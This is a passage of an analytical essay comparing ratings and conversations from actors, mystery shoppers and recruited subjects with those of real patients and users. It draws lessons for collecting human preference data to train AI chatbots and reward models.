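With two actor ratings per doctor, the reliability of a doctor's average rating is 2 × 0.40 / 1.40, or 0.57. For the patients, it is 49 × 0.07 / (1 + 48 × 0.07), or 0.79, reported as 0.78, presumably from unrounded figures. The patients' averages were more reliable only because there were so many patients. A reliability of 0.9 would take 14 actors or 120 patients per doctor.

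The highest correlation that two imperfect measurements can be expected to show is the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

√(0.57 × 0.78) = 0.67

So even if actors and patients had held exactly the same view of every doctor, their averages would have correlated at only about 0.67. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation was 0.30. Dividing it by the ceiling gives an estimate of the correlation without noise:

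0.30 / 0.67 = 0.45

The paper reports 0.47. Its rounded figures give a slightly different value, but the difference is too small to matter. With either value, the two groups' underlying views of the doctors share at most a little over a fifth of their variance.

The estimate is rough. With 96 doctors, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.47, or 0.16 to 0.71 after the correction, and uncertainty about the reliabilities widens that range. Actors and patients may agree rather more than the estimate indicates, but noise probably doesn't explain all of their disagreement.

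### Consistent ratings of something else

Actors can rate doctors more consistently than patients do and still predict patients' ratings poorly, because reliability reflects everything that raters of one kind have in common, including their standards. Suppose that all actors reward a doctor who starts with a broad question and doesn't interrupt, while patients care most about whether the doctor rings back with test results. The actors would agree with one another about each doctor, and hiring more of them would give an even steadier measure of who interrupts, but no information about who rings back.

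*Simulated consultations*, a sociolinguistic critique of examinations with simulated patients, argues that the conditions of a simulated consultation "expect and reward" a particular style of interaction. Raters who reward the same style will agree with one another, regardless of what real patients think of it.

The Rochester figures also suggest that the actors were consistent because they saw much bigger differences between doctors. If the standard deviations in the table are taken at face value, doctors' underlying scores varied by about 3 points around the average when actors rated them and by less than 1 point when patients did. Ratings of the same doctor varied by about 3.8 points among actors and 3.0 among patients, so the actors were no steadier from visit to visit.

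*Reliability of consultation skills assessments using standardised versus real patients* (2011) compared observers' ratings of trainee general practitioners with each kind of patient. Ratings reached acceptable reliability with a smaller sample of consultations when the patients were real, so a scripted patient does not automatically make an assessment more reliable. This suggests that the advantage in Rochester came from using the actors as raters rather than from the cases they played.

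Using more actors would have done little to improve predictions of how a doctor's patients in general rate that doctor. If the true correlation between the actors' view and the patients' is 0.45, the average rating from n actors correlates with the patients' overall rating at 0.45 times the square root of that average's reliability, so it cannot exceed 0.45 however many actors are used. For the average rating from n patients, the correlation is the square root of that average's reliability alone. Fiscella and colleagues did not make this calculation, but it follows from their numbers.

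| Raters per doctor | Actors' correlation with patients' overall verdict | Patients' correlation with that verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 14 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| 49 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

One actor's rating predicts the verdict about as well as one patient's, but four patients' ratings predict it better than any number of actors' ratings could. This is because averaging more ratings reduces noise but doesn't remove a difference in standards between actors and patients. If the true correlation were 0.71, the top of the range above, it would take about 14 patients to predict the verdict better than an unlimited number of actors.

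The calculation treats real patients' ratings as the target, but Fiscella and colleagues did not. They had expected trained actors to give "a more objective (though much narrower) assessment" and thought the results fitted that view. They questioned whether patients' ratings alone should decide doctors' pay, and acknowledged that no outside standard exists to show which group was right.

### Why the two groups might disagree

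Real patients usually choose their doctor, and the ones who dislike the choice tend to leave. More than half of the patients in Rochester had known their doctor for over five years, and fewer than 8% had known theirs for less than a year. Patients who stay get used to the doctor's manner, see few other doctors for comparison, and may not want to think they keep going back to someone who treats them badly.

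Loyalty of this kind explains the high marks and the small differences between doctors well. It explains the different order less well, because moving every doctor's ratings closer to the top of the scale doesn't change their order, and the correction for unreliability already allows for the extra noise. Loyalty could change the order if it built up more for some doctors than for others. For example, a brusque doctor whose unhappy patients have all left might outscore a kinder one who still has some unhappy patients. The researchers adjusted for the length of the relationship, but they had no ratings from patients who had left.

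Timing is another possible cause. The patients answered before their appointment and so summed up their whole experience of the doctor, while the actors answered straight after a single visit. About halfway through the project, the team added a second questionnaire on how patient-centred the doctor had been, which both groups filled in after the visit. The pattern barely changed among the 1,730 patients and 57 doctors it covered. Patients gave 51.5 points out of 56 and actors 38.2, and the doctor accounted for 6% of the variance in patients' ratings and 40% in actors'. The correlation between the groups was 0.26, which rises to roughly 0.42 with the same correction, based on about 30 patients per doctor.

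Asking everyone after the visit therefore does not seem to bring the ratings of standardized and real patients much closer. But the second questionnaire did not remove the effect of real patients' long acquaintance with their doctors. These patients' ratings before and after visits correlated at 0.74 across doctors, which suggests that much of what they reported was a settled opinion of the doctor rather than a reaction to that day's appointment.

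The actors may have been unusual too. There were only five, all white and middle-aged, and each made at least 25 visits. Fiscella and colleagues call such people potential "connoisseurs" because they can compare many doctors in a short time, which ordinary patients almost never do. The statistical model adjusted for how harsh each actor was overall but could not adjust for tastes the five shared, so another five might have ranked the doctors differently.

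Actors and patients did not judge the same thing, which is perhaps the hardest objection to answer. The actors came as new patients with a new complaint, so they had no chance to learn whether a doctor would support them through a bad year or remember what mattered to their family. The doctor also had no history with them to draw on. Each group could have been right about a different part of the doctor's work. In the terms used for AI data, the study mixes the input gap with the judgment gap. Fiscella and colleagues say they cannot tell which cause dominated, and that a better test would use only new patients and question both groups after the visit.

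### Other comparisons of ratings

Fiscella and colleagues cite an earlier Canadian study of similar design by Tamblyn and colleagues (1994), which found a corrected correlation of 0.51 between standardized and real patients' ratings of 26 residents (doctors in specialist training). Residents have probably not had time to acquire long-term patients, so the similar result is some evidence against long acquaintance as the main explanation. But with 26 doctors, even an uncorrected correlation of 0.51 would have a confidence interval from about 0.15 to 0.75.

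For *A comparison of the scorings of real and standardized patients*, Rezaei and Mehrabani (2014) had 93 real and 90 standardized patients score 80 doctors in private practice in Shiraz, Iran. They report that real patients scored the doctors' communication higher, at 59% against 17%. Those percentages are hard to interpret. They can't both be the share of raters who gave a good score, because the overall share would then fall between 17% and 59%, and the paper's breakdown by marital status puts it at 60% of all 183 raters. They also describe their result as contrary to that of Fiscella and colleagues, although both teams found that real patients gave higher scores. The study has roughly one rating of each kind per doctor and reports no correlation, so at most it supports the finding that real patients give higher scores, and it doesn't show whether the two groups would rank doctors alike.

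A large Chinese study reached a more favourable conclusion. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Patient satisfaction and its health provider-related determinants in primary health facilities*, sent unannounced standardized patients on 1,138 visits to rural clinics and health centres, and had 632 residents of 105 villages rate their local doctors. They report that the two groups' scores were consistent. However, the residents answered different questions on a different scale, so we cannot tell whether one group rated doctors higher. Gao and colleagues also tested consistency with a regression, which can detect even a weak association between the two scores. The correlation could therefore be similar to the one in Rochester. It might also be stronger, because the actors were local villagers, who perhaps judge doctors more as their neighbours do.

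*Actual and Standardized Patient Evaluations of Medical Students' Skills* (Sattler, Merrell and colleagues, 2017) gives evidence of what each group values, which the results above do not. It examined which ratings of a medical student correlated with willingness to recommend that student to others. Trust was the strongest or among the strongest correlates in both groups. Among actual patients, the other strong correlates were that the student had discussed treatment (0.89) and reviewed the next steps (0.88). Among standardized patients, they were that the student seemed professionally competent (0.86) and had made a personal connection (0.76).

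This difference makes sense because real patients have to act on the consultation after they go home, so the next steps matter more to them than to actors. But all of these correlations are very high, which suggests that raters formed one overall impression and marked every item to match it. The items are also nearly tied, so their ranking could easily change in another sample. It is therefore still a hypothesis that enacted users undervalue the parts of a response that are useful only to someone who has to act on it.

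### When both judges see the same consultation

Researchers can isolate the judgment gap only by having different people rate the same conversation. No study described here has done this with an actor and a real patient, but several have come close.

Gude, Grimstad and colleagues (2015), in *Can we rely on simulated patients' satisfaction with their consultation*, compared actresses' satisfaction ratings with a psychiatrist's scores for doctors' communication skills. Four actresses played a woman who had found blood on the toilet paper and feared bowel cancer, which had killed her mother. They rehearsed the role for a day but had no training in judging doctors. After each of 62 consultations with young Norwegian doctors, the actress rated her satisfaction as if she had been a real patient, and the psychiatrist later scored the video. The researchers split each set of scores at its midpoint.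 The actress and the psychiatrist put 73% of the consultations in the same half, compared with 50% expected by chance.

In eight consultations, the actress was satisfied and the psychiatrist was not. The actress reported more relief from the fear of cancer in these consultations than in the others. This supports role-play, since a woman with no symptoms seems to have judged the doctor partly as her frightened character would. But eight consultations are thin evidence, and the actress may have looked for reassurance because she knew the script centred on a fear of cancer. Gude and colleagues had no real patients with the same fear to compare her with.

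In *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016) compared real patients' ratings with those of trained observers. Patients at English general practices rated their consultation immediately afterwards, and four doctors experienced in teaching communication scored videos of 56 of these consultations. The observers' average score was fairly reliable (0.77), but its correlation with the patients' scores was only 0.29, or 0.33 after correction for the observers' unreliability. Patients mostly agreed with the observers about good consultations, but they gave at least 75 points out of 100 to eight of the 19 consultations that the observers placed in the bottom third.

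Here patient and observer judged the same words, so a difference in the conversation cannot explain the gap. The observers were neither actors nor patients, and they could not know about the patient's past experience with that doctor. A contractor who rates AI responses to a stranger's prompt is in much the same position.

The opposite test keeps the rater fixed and changes the patient. In *Teaching communication skills in clinical settings*, faculty members scored trainees' interviews with both standardized and real patients at three points in a course. Average scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.71 with standardized patients and from 0.70 to 0.72 with real ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. If trainees really behaved that similarly with both, most of the gap in Rochester would have to come from the raters. But independent coders found clear differences in how Swedish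 vets spoke to actors and to real clients, so differences in the conversation probably contribute to the gap as well.

Training patients may lower the ratings they give even when they aren't playing a role. Sikombe, Pry and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of patient exit interviews with unannounced standardised patients*, surveyed 3,526 people receiving HIV treatment at 16 clinics in Lusaka, Zambia. Just before their appointments, 1,111 of them received 40 to 60 minutes of training on the survey questions, the national standards of care, and how to be observant while behaving naturally. After attending for their own treatment, the trained patients reported poor experiences 1.64 times as often as the untrained patients, after adjustment for age, education and other differences. For example, 16.4% of trained patients reported seeing staff behave rudely, compared with 6.8% of untrained patients.

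The two groups gave almost identical answers to factual questions. Laboratory results had gone missing for 11.3% of the trained patients and 11.1% of the untrained, and about 2% in each group could not collect their medicine. This suggests that the clinics served both groups about equally well and that the training changed what patients noticed or were willing to report. However, the researchers did not assign patients to the groups at random. In the trained group, 40% were returning after a break in treatment, compared with 16% of the untrained, and statistical adjustment may not have fully removed the effect of this difference.

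If the training was responsible, part of the difference between standardized and real patients' ratings comes from being taught what good care looks like rather than from pretending to be ill. AI developers also teach their contractors what a good response looks like, so a contractor who brought a genuine problem to the task could still rate the responses differently from an ordinary user because of the guidelines they had read.

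### How real patients hold back criticism

Real patients' ratings also reflect their opinions imperfectly. In *Investigating the meaning of 'good' or 'very good' patient evaluations of care*, Burt, Newbould and colleagues (2017) asked 50 patients to rate seven aspects of a consultation immediately afterwards, then interviewed them within four weeks while showing them a video of it. None of the 350 possible answers was "poor" or "very poor", although the researchers had deliberately chosen practices with below-average scores.

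Patients were less positive in the interviews than on the questionnaire. Two doctors classified the patients' comments without knowing what each patient had ticked. When a patient had ticked "very good" for an aspect, 84.6% of the comments on it were positive. For aspects ticked "good", only 41.9% of the comments were positive and 18.9% were negative. One patient who had answered favourably on the questionnaire told the interviewer, "No, he didn't listen to me."

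The negative comments came from seven people, so the 18.9% could be far off (its confidence interval runs from 6.7% to 43.3%). Some patients may also have changed their minds in the intervening weeks, or noticed things on the video that they had missed in the room. Burt and colleagues suggest that patients may feel inhibited about criticizing a doctor on a form, and that they may find it hard to grade care that was neither excellent nor bad.

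Other evidence also suggests that real patients hold back criticism. In their earlier paper, Burt and colleagues cite research in which orthopaedic patients interpreted their treatment favourably because they depended on the staff and wanted to stay on good terms with them. Users of mental health services made allowances for poor care instead of rating it lower. Ratings also depend on how patients are asked. *Real-time Patient Experience Surveys Lead to Better Scores* (Willner, 2025) compared the usual survey at an American hospital with answers that emergency patients gave in person to a trained volunteer before they went home. The in-person ratings were higher, but only half of the patients approached agreed to take part, which may explain some of the difference.

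The best argument that standardized patients' lower marks are more accurate is that actors don't need to stay on good terms with the doctor, so they can be frank. That would justify using them to find doctors whose faults real patients are too polite to report. But politeness biases the ranking of doctors only if it varies from one doctor to another, as it might if patients are more forgiving of a charming doctor. If it varies only between patients, it is noise, and averaging 49 ratings removes most of it. Burt and colleagues recommend using real patients' scores to compare doctors, but not to decide whether a doctor is good enough.

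AI users depend less on a chatbot than patients do on a doctor, although their feedback has its own distortions. A forced choice between two responses also avoids one difficulty patients have in rating doctors, because a user who would call both responses "good" must still say which was better.

### Agreement among annotators

When annotators check a plain fact about a response, their agreement is good evidence that they are right, because the answer doesn't depend on who they are. Their agreement about which response is more comforting is weaker evidence. They may agree because they have read the same guidelines, rated hundreds of similar conversations, or never needed the help they were asking for. Each of these makes their choices more alike without bringing them closer to those of a bereaved user. Training can also increase agreement with experts. Gude and colleagues cite a small study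 in which actors trained as assessors reached a correlation of 0.81 with professional observers, but the ratings of the patients in Zambia who received training moved away from those of untrained patients.

Low agreement among genuine users is a poor reason to discard their judgments. In Rochester, two patients of the same doctor agreed so little that a quality check designed for annotators would probably have rejected them both, yet the average of enough patients' ratings was more reliable than the average of the two actors' ratings. Some of the disagreement may also reflect real differences in what people want. One grieving person may want practical advice, while another may want to talk about her mother.

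The correlation of 0.45 comes from American doctors two decades ago and should not be used as an estimate for chatbots. Annotators compare single responses, whereas the real patients rated doctors they already knew, so annotators might match users much better than the actors matched patients, or worse. A developer can find out by having genuine users and annotators judge the same responses, then correcting the correlation for unreliability in both groups, as Fiscella and colleagues did. This requires enough users for a stable average, but far fewer than would be needed to produce the full set of training data. Without this check, a developer who raises agreement among annotators from 73% to 90% cannot tell whether their judgments have moved closer to those of users or only to each other's, and the difference matters more once a reward model trained on those judgments is used to select responses.

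## How enacted conversations differ from real ones

The Rochester comparison of actors and patients could not separate how each group rated a doctor from what was said in their conversations with the doctor. Other researchers have compared what people say or write when they enact a situation with what people say or write when they are really in it. They have studied police interviews, medical consultations, calls to vets, calls to a bus timetable service, and suicide notes. None of these studies involved a modern chatbot, but they show what tends to be missing when people enact a need.

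### Talking for an assessor

Conversation analysts transcribe recordings in fine detail, including pauses, breaths and false starts, and work out what each turn does. Stokoe (2013), in *The (in)authenticity of simulated talk*, used this method to compare how British police officers opened interviews with real suspects and with role-players in training. Guidelines require officers to do certain things at the start, such as identifying everyone present. The officers did these things in both settings, but their versions in training were more elaborate or exaggerated, which made them visible to an assessor. In training they also did some things that never occurred in the real interviews, including an exchange about first names, according to Pilnick, Trusson and colleagues (2018), in *Using conversation analysis to inform role play and simulated interaction*. Police guidance recommends establishing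 rapport, and using first names is an easy way to show that you are doing it.

Doctors use different phrases in role-played examinations than they do with real patients. Atkins (2019), in *Assessing health professionals' communication through role-play*, compared 50 consultations from a British examination for general practitioners with 37 real ones recorded in London surgeries. In the examination, role-players played the patients and an examiner watched. Seven of the ten most frequent phrases of three to five words in the examination were versions of "tell me a bit more about". Doctors in the surgeries hardly ever used them. In 28 of the 50 examination consultations, the candidate used such a phrase near the start, often after a sentence of sympathy.

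The candidates had good reason to ask for more, because the role-players told them little. After the doctor's opening question, role-players described the problem for an average of 11.1 seconds. Atkins compares this with an average of 27 seconds that Heritage and Robinson (2006) found for real patients. The figures come from separate studies, so the comparison is rough, but the London recordings also suggest that real patients say more at the start. In one, the doctor said "morning" and did not speak again for nearly two minutes, while a woman described tiredness and dizziness, went on to bullying at work, and started to cry. Overall, candidates did about 68% of the talking in the examination, and doctors did about 61% in the surgeries.

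Assessment would make people more explicit because examiners can credit only what they observe. Atkins borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's term "ratified overhearer" for a listener who everyone knows is there and for whose benefit some of the talk takes place. The doctor whose patient was crying just passed her a box of tissues, which was enough because only the patient needed to notice. A candidate who did the same might get no marks for empathy, so candidates say aloud that they understand the patient's worry. Examiners complained that such phrases sounded formulaic, yet candidates who passed used formulaic phrases slightly more often than those who failed.

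Both studies assessed the professionals, whereas in preference data the paid worker plays the user. But the worker also has an overhearer, the developer, who may read the conversation and may stop sending tasks to someone who seems not to have followed the instructions. The surest way for workers to show that they are playing a bereaved person is to announce the death in the first message. Neither study tested crowdworkers, so this is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

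The role-players are brief because the examination gives them fixed opening lines, so that every candidate starts from the same point. The 11 seconds therefore reflect the script, and the same actors might talk for much longer if they were free to. Developers who hand out scenario cards face the same problem, because a card is also a script, and usually a shorter one.

Role-players do not always say less than patients would. De la Croix and Skelton (2009), in *The reality of role play*, counted words in 100 examinations of third-year medical students and found that the simulated patients did 55% of the talking and 74% of the interrupting. This result probably differs from Atkins's because inexperienced students run out of things to ask, and the role-player steps in to give them chances to show their skills. Role-players seem to say as much as the exercise requires. De la Croix and Skelton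 (2013) argued that such consultations need only be realistic enough for teaching. That is reasonable for a medical school, but not for a developer who wants to learn what users say.

### Callers without a pet

Everyone in an examination knows that it is one. When mystery shoppers pose as customers to check on a service, the staff don't know which calls are fake, so any difference between fake and real calls has to start with the caller.

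In *Can humans simulate talking like other humans?*, Stokoe, Sikveland and colleagues (2020) compared 48 mystery shoppers' calls to veterinary practices in Britain and Ireland with 63 calls from pet owners. The owners mostly wanted appointments. The shoppers almost always asked what something cost, although nobody had scripted this, and they turned down appointments that receptionists offered. Their calls averaged 78 seconds, compared with 110 for the owners' calls. The longest call from a shopper took just over two and a half minutes, and the longest from an owner took six and a half.

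The owners also volunteered more information. In 27% of their calls, they gave the pet's name before anyone asked, and no shopper did this. They explained why they were calling, such as a dog's bad ear or a Labrador being off his food. One said she was worried about her puppy, and no shopper said anything comparable. Receptionists asked 19 shoppers about the animal's breed or weight, and 15 stumbled over the answer. One did not know their own dog's weight. The two owners who were asked such a question answered fluently, but two is too few for a comparison.

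Much of this gap comes from the type of call. A question about price can be answered quickly and without the pet's name, so comparing only price enquiries would probably show a smaller gap. But the shoppers' preference for price enquiries is itself a difference between them and real callers. They may have chosen these calls because they need no follow-up, whereas someone has to cancel an appointment made for an invented pet. Workers who invent requests for a chatbot may prefer questions that one good answer will settle, for a similar reason.

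The choice of request also limits what the other party can do well or badly. One owner called to cancel a puppy's socialization class because she needed an emergency doctor's appointment for an infected insect bite. The receptionist was horrified and said so. The shoppers never gave a receptionist a reason to show sympathy like this, so a practice that relied on their reports would learn whether its staff could quote a price but very little about whether they were kind.

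### Patients who accept the plan

Enacted patients may also be too easy to persuade. In *A Simulated Patient Protocol for Implementing Evidence-Based Practices in Health Care Delivery*, Green, Hamm and colleagues (2023) had 12 primary care clinicians try out new guidance on long-term opioid treatment for chronic pain. The six cases involved difficult behaviour, such as missed appointments, alcohol use or requests for a higher dose. Each clinician saw two simulated patients by video, with three visits with each compressed into an hour.

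Many of the clinicians found the simulated patients very realistic, and one was "shocked" at how good they were. But some said their own patients would never have agreed to the plans the simulated ones accepted. One clinician described the simulated patients as calm, reasonable, and much better informed about health than many of the practice's real patients. Another said some real patients refuse whatever the doctor suggests, however good the relationship.

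Green and colleagues suggest a plausible cause. The programme that supplied the simulated patients trains them to recognize and reward a clinician's skill, so they give way when a clinician handles a refusal well. The evidence is clinicians' impressions, and difficult patients may be easier to remember than cooperative ones. Not every clinician raised the point, and nobody counted refusals in the simulation or in practice. Still, the complaint came from clinicians who had seen different cases, so one badly written script cannot explain it.

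The difference between enacted and real conversations matters most for an AI system after its first response. Suppose a chatbot suggests that someone with insomnia keep a sleep diary. An enacted user thanks it, and the conversation ends or moves on. A genuine user may reply that she tried a diary last year and it made things worse. If users rarely reject advice in the training data, the system gets little practice at responding when they do. Language models that play the user also tend to be too cooperative.

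### Suicide notes written on request

The oldest comparison of this kind uses 66 notes that the psychologists Edwin Shneidman and Norman Farberow published in *Clues to Suicide* (1957). Half were written by men who had died by suicide, and half by similar men who were not suicidal but whom researchers had asked to imagine the situation and write a note. The request resembles a scenario card, except that it concerns a user in an extreme state.

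In *Suicide Note Classification Using Natural Language Processing*, Pestian, Nasrallah and colleagues (2010) asked 31 psychiatric trainees and 11 mental health professionals to decide which suicide notes were genuine. The trainees were right 49% of the time, no better than chance, and the professionals 63%. The best of nine machine-learning programs was right 78% of the time. In an earlier study, *Using Natural Language Processing to Classify Suicide Notes*, Pestian, Matykiewicz and colleagues (2008) reported 71% for professionals and 78% for the program, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 66 notes, 78% has a confidence interval of roughly 67% to 86%, so the program did better than chance, but its lead over professionals is uncertain.

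The two sets of notes differ, even though people have trouble seeing how. Jones and Bennell (2007), in *The Development and Validation of Statistical Prediction Rules*, found that a rule using every feature they had coded was the most accurate at separating them, but one using only average sentence length and the expression of positive feeling did about as well. Their optimal rule had an accuracy of 0.82, on a scale where guessing would give 0.5. The genuine notes were longer overall but had shorter sentences. They contained more affection and other positive feeling, and more instructions to the people left behind. It seems that men who imagined being suicidal wrote about despair, while men who were suicidal also wrote to particular people about practical things.

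These studies support one another less than they appear to, because they all used the same small collection of notes, which is some seventy years old and contains only men's writing. Unlike someone messaging a chatbot, the writer of a note also doesn't expect a reply. The results don't show how suicidal people write to an AI system, where some put the risk in coded terms, but they do cast doubt on the common practice of asking an expert whether role-played messages are realistic. Psychiatric trainees could not tell real notes from imagined ones, so their approval would not have shown that the notes were realistic. A reward model can still learn the kind of pattern that the machine-learning programs found, and its developers may never notice that it has learned how people write when they only imagine being suicidal.

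### Acted and spontaneous emotion in the voice

Two of the veterinary calls were about putting an animal to sleep. A rabbit's owner sniffed, spoke in a wobbly, croaky voice, and broke off before the word "sleep". A mystery shopper asking about a dog hesitated a good deal but showed none of these signs, said the whole phrase, and asked the price. Stokoe and colleagues had too few such calls for a proper comparison, and the shopper was not a trained actor.

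Listeners often mistake professional actors' emotional speech for the real thing. For *Encoding conditions affect recognition of vocally expressed emotions across cultures* (2013), Jürgens, Drolet and colleagues took short recordings of angry, sad, joyful and frightened people from German radio archives and had professional actors re-enact them. They played both versions to 120 listeners in Germany, Romania and Indonesia. The listeners correctly identified which recordings were acted about 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

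The listeners nevertheless recognized anger more accurately when it was acted, and sadness more accurately when it was genuine. In an earlier acoustic analysis, Jürgens, Hammerschmidt and Fischer (2011) found that acted speech differed in voice quality and had a more variable pitch. As with the suicide notes, the differences were measurable, but listeners mostly could not use them to tell the recordings apart.

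The result for sadness is a concern for developers of voice assistants, because an assistant trained on acted sadness might do worse with real sadness. The listeners' failure to spot the acting offers limited reassurance about text chatbots. The actors repeated words that real people had said, so the researchers compared only the voices. A worker who plays a bereaved user by text has to invent the words, which these actors did not have to do.

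### Recruited and real callers

The closest precedent for chatbot testing is Let's Go, an automated telephone system built at Carnegie Mellon University that gave out Pittsburgh bus times when the transport authority's operators were off duty. *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) compares 102 calls by recruited subjects with 200 calls made by the public over four days. The subjects were 39 people from the University of Pittsburgh, all native speakers of American English, who each called from a laboratory landline to ask about three assigned journeys. This was standard practice, and only one of the 15 earlier studies that the team surveyed had recruited likely users of the system.

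| | Recruited callers | Real callers |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in which the system gave a result | 80.7% | 67% |
| First utterances with only background noise | 2% | 20% |
| Typical opening | A starting point or destination | A bus route number |
| Words per turn, and turns per call | More | Fewer |
| Requests for help, interruptions, use of the keypad | Fewer | More |

The system's success rate was almost 14 percentage points higher with recruited callers than with real users. The confidence interval for that gap runs from about 4 to 24 points if every call is treated as independent, but the true interval is wider because each recruit made several calls. The recruits had the higher success rate even though one of their three tasks required a change of bus, which the system could not handle properly. Ai and colleagues conclude that recruits are more patient and try harder. The success rates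 include calls in which the system only told the caller that it did not cover the route, so they don't show how many people found their bus.

The recruits were acting out a need, but that is only one possible cause of the difference. They were also in a quiet room and had practised for two minutes, while the public might have been calling from the street, worried about missing a bus. Members of the public may also have had accents that the speech recognizer handled less well. For a developer, though, these causes occur together, because paid workers also sit somewhere quiet, know the system, and want to finish the task.

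The opening requests show the effect of the instructions more clearly. Each task gave the recruits a starting point, a destination and a time limit, so they asked how to get from one place to another. Many real callers already knew which bus they wanted and only needed the time. The researchers avoided influencing the recruits' wording by using maps and pictures instead of written instructions, but the cards still determined what the recruits asked for.

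The conversations were similar in other ways. Recruits and real callers spent about the same share of their turns giving information, and Ai and colleagues found no difference in the overall structure of the dialogues. They think recruits may therefore be good enough for modelling the sequence of steps in a call, but not for modelling problems such as interruptions. This is some evidence that the input gap is small when the task dictates the steps, such as when callers must give a place, a destination and a time, but emotional support has no such fixed list.

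### What a short brief leaves out

Mystery shoppers calling veterinary practices hurried through calls that owners would have drawn out, while recruits in the bus study talked for longer than the public, so length alone won't identify an enacted conversation. Both groups had a task to complete and would lose nothing if the answer was useless. The brief describes only the task, so the actor has to supply everything else.

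The patient's history is the easiest thing to lose in an enacted consultation. Pilnick and colleagues describe a comparison of real and simulated surgical consultations in which real patients related their symptoms to earlier illnesses and explained how they had come to see the surgeon. The simulated patients presented their symptoms as strange and new, and did not mention a referral, although patients need one to see such a specialist. In *Postgraduate trainees as simulated patients in psychiatric training* (Chaturvedi and Chandra, 2010), psychiatric trainees in Bangalore received a short case description about an hour before playing the patient. One described a 21-year-old student with poor sleep and a fear of vehicles after a bus accident. Of 15 trainees, 12 said they needed more information, even though a senior colleague had coached them and they already knew about such patients.

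A role-play brief also removes ambiguity, because its author has already decided what the problem is. For example, a brief might describe a student whose fear of vehicles disturbs his sleep. A real student with that fear might think he has a sleep problem and never mention vehicles. Reluctance is lost too, because the brief lists what the actor should disclose but seldom what the person would rather not discuss, or for how long they would avoid it. A brief usually gives its character one motive, such as wanting to sleep better. Real people may also want a sick note, or reassurance that they are not going mad, and some of these wishes conflict.

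Better preparation can restore some of what role-play loses. A patient's history is mostly facts, so it helps to give the actor a longer brief or have them talk to someone who has had the illness. Chaturvedi and Chandra recommend fuller descriptions and rehearsal, with a debriefing afterwards for roles that involve grief or a suicide attempt. Pilnick and colleagues propose that trainers study recordings of real patients and teach actors how those patients behave, including when they ask questions and how they respond to information. That could bring back some of the ambiguity and reluctance, since an actor can learn to mention the important thing late. Stokoe and colleagues advise mystery-shopping companies to study real calls first, and perhaps to have shoppers make appointments and cancel them later.

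Lived experience is valuable but does not guarantee realistic role-play. Three patients who had experience with opioids sat on the board that reviewed Green and colleagues' cases, but the simulated patients still gave in too easily. Reviewers can correct what a character knows or says at the outset, but the actor decides in the moment whether to accept a plan. People who play a version of their own past might resist more convincingly, but they would have to relive it, and Pilnick and colleagues report that acting such parts can cause stress and anxiety. Critics cited in the same review also warn that people tend to embellish when they recount medical encounters.

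Mixed motives are probably the hardest to reproduce in role-play, because whoever writes the actor's brief can include only the motives they know about. Copying a genuine user's first message, with that user's consent, preserves its contradictions, but from the second message on the actor has to guess which of their conflicting wishes the user would act on.

### A constructed pair of messages

Both of the following messages are constructed. The first is what a worker might write from a card that reads "your mother died three weeks ago and you cannot sleep":

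> Hi. My mother passed away three weeks ago and I'm really struggling with my grief. I can't sleep at night. What can I do to cope?

The second is what a woman in that position might write:

> how long do you have to keep paying a phone contract for someone whos died. its £18 a month but if i cancel does the voicemail go straight away. also what helps with sleep, NOT baths or camomile tea

The woman does not say who died or mention grief. She has already tried the usual advice on sleep. She wants to stop paying £18 a month but keep the recording of her mother's voice.

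Suppose a worker playing a bereaved user announces a death and asks for advice on sleep. The system offers two responses with the same advice, one of which begins with condolences. The worker picks that one, and the reward model learns to score condolences higher when a message announces a death. This will help the many bereaved people who do write like the worker.

Suppose both responses to the woman's message explain how to cancel the contract, but one first warns her that the voicemail may disappear and suggests saving a copy. If she picks that one, her choice gives the reward model evidence that a detail in a practical question can matter more than the question itself. The worker's message contains no such detail, so a choice between responses to it could not provide that evidence. A system trained only on messages like the worker's might send the woman the contract terms and a list of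 sleep tips without mentioning the voicemail.

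## How people judge situations they only imagine

Suppose a worker receives the bereaved woman's message about the phone contract word for word. This closes the input gap, but the worker still has to choose between the two responses by imagining what she would want. Psychologists and economists have tested how well people imagine being in a situation, usually by asking some people what they would do in it and observing others who are actually in it. The two groups often differ a great deal. But most of these experiments measured what people did or felt, not which advice they preferred, so they are only indirect evidence about the judgment gap.

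### Expecting anger and feeling fear

In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) asked 197 women aged 18 to 21 to imagine a job interview with a 32-year-old man. The imagined interviewer asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. The researchers told the women to write how they would react, not how they should. Of the women, 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one of the questions, and 16% said they would walk out.

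The researchers then advertised a research job and interviewed 50 women who believed it was real. Half, chosen at random, were asked the same three questions. The other half were asked three equally surprising but inoffensive ones, such as whether people found them morbid. All 25 women in the first group answered every question, and none walked out, told the interviewer off or reported him. About a third politely asked why he wanted to know, mostly at the end, when he invited questions. The sample is small, but if 14% or more of such women would refuse to answer, it would be unlikely for all 25 to answer.

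Among the women who imagined the interview, 27% expected to feel angry and 2% expected to feel afraid. Among those who went through it, 16% reported anger and 40% reported some fear. The difference in anger could be due to chance. The difference in fear is too large for that, but it may be exaggerated, because the interviewees rated a list of emotions while the other women seem to have described their feelings in their own words. Someone who would mark "afraid" on a list might not think to write it down. The comparison between interviews with and without harassing questions is more reliable, because the interviewees were randomly assigned to one or the other. Women asked the harassing questions were more afraid, and the more afraid they were, the less they challenged the interviewer (a correlation of −0.40).

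The interviewees also wanted the job, so objecting could have hurt their chances, while the women who imagined the interview could refuse without risk. That makes it hard to separate the effect of fear from the effect of the stakes, but a developer has less reason to separate them because a paid worker lacks both. For example, a worker might play a woman whose manager makes such remarks and choose between a response that helps her write a complaint and one that helps her get through Monday's meeting and keep a record. The worker, who expects her to be angry, may pick the complaint. A woman actually in that situation may be too frightened of losing her job to want it, although she might also welcome encouragement to complain, and Woodzicka and LaFrance did not ask what advice anyone wanted.

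### Distress that does not come

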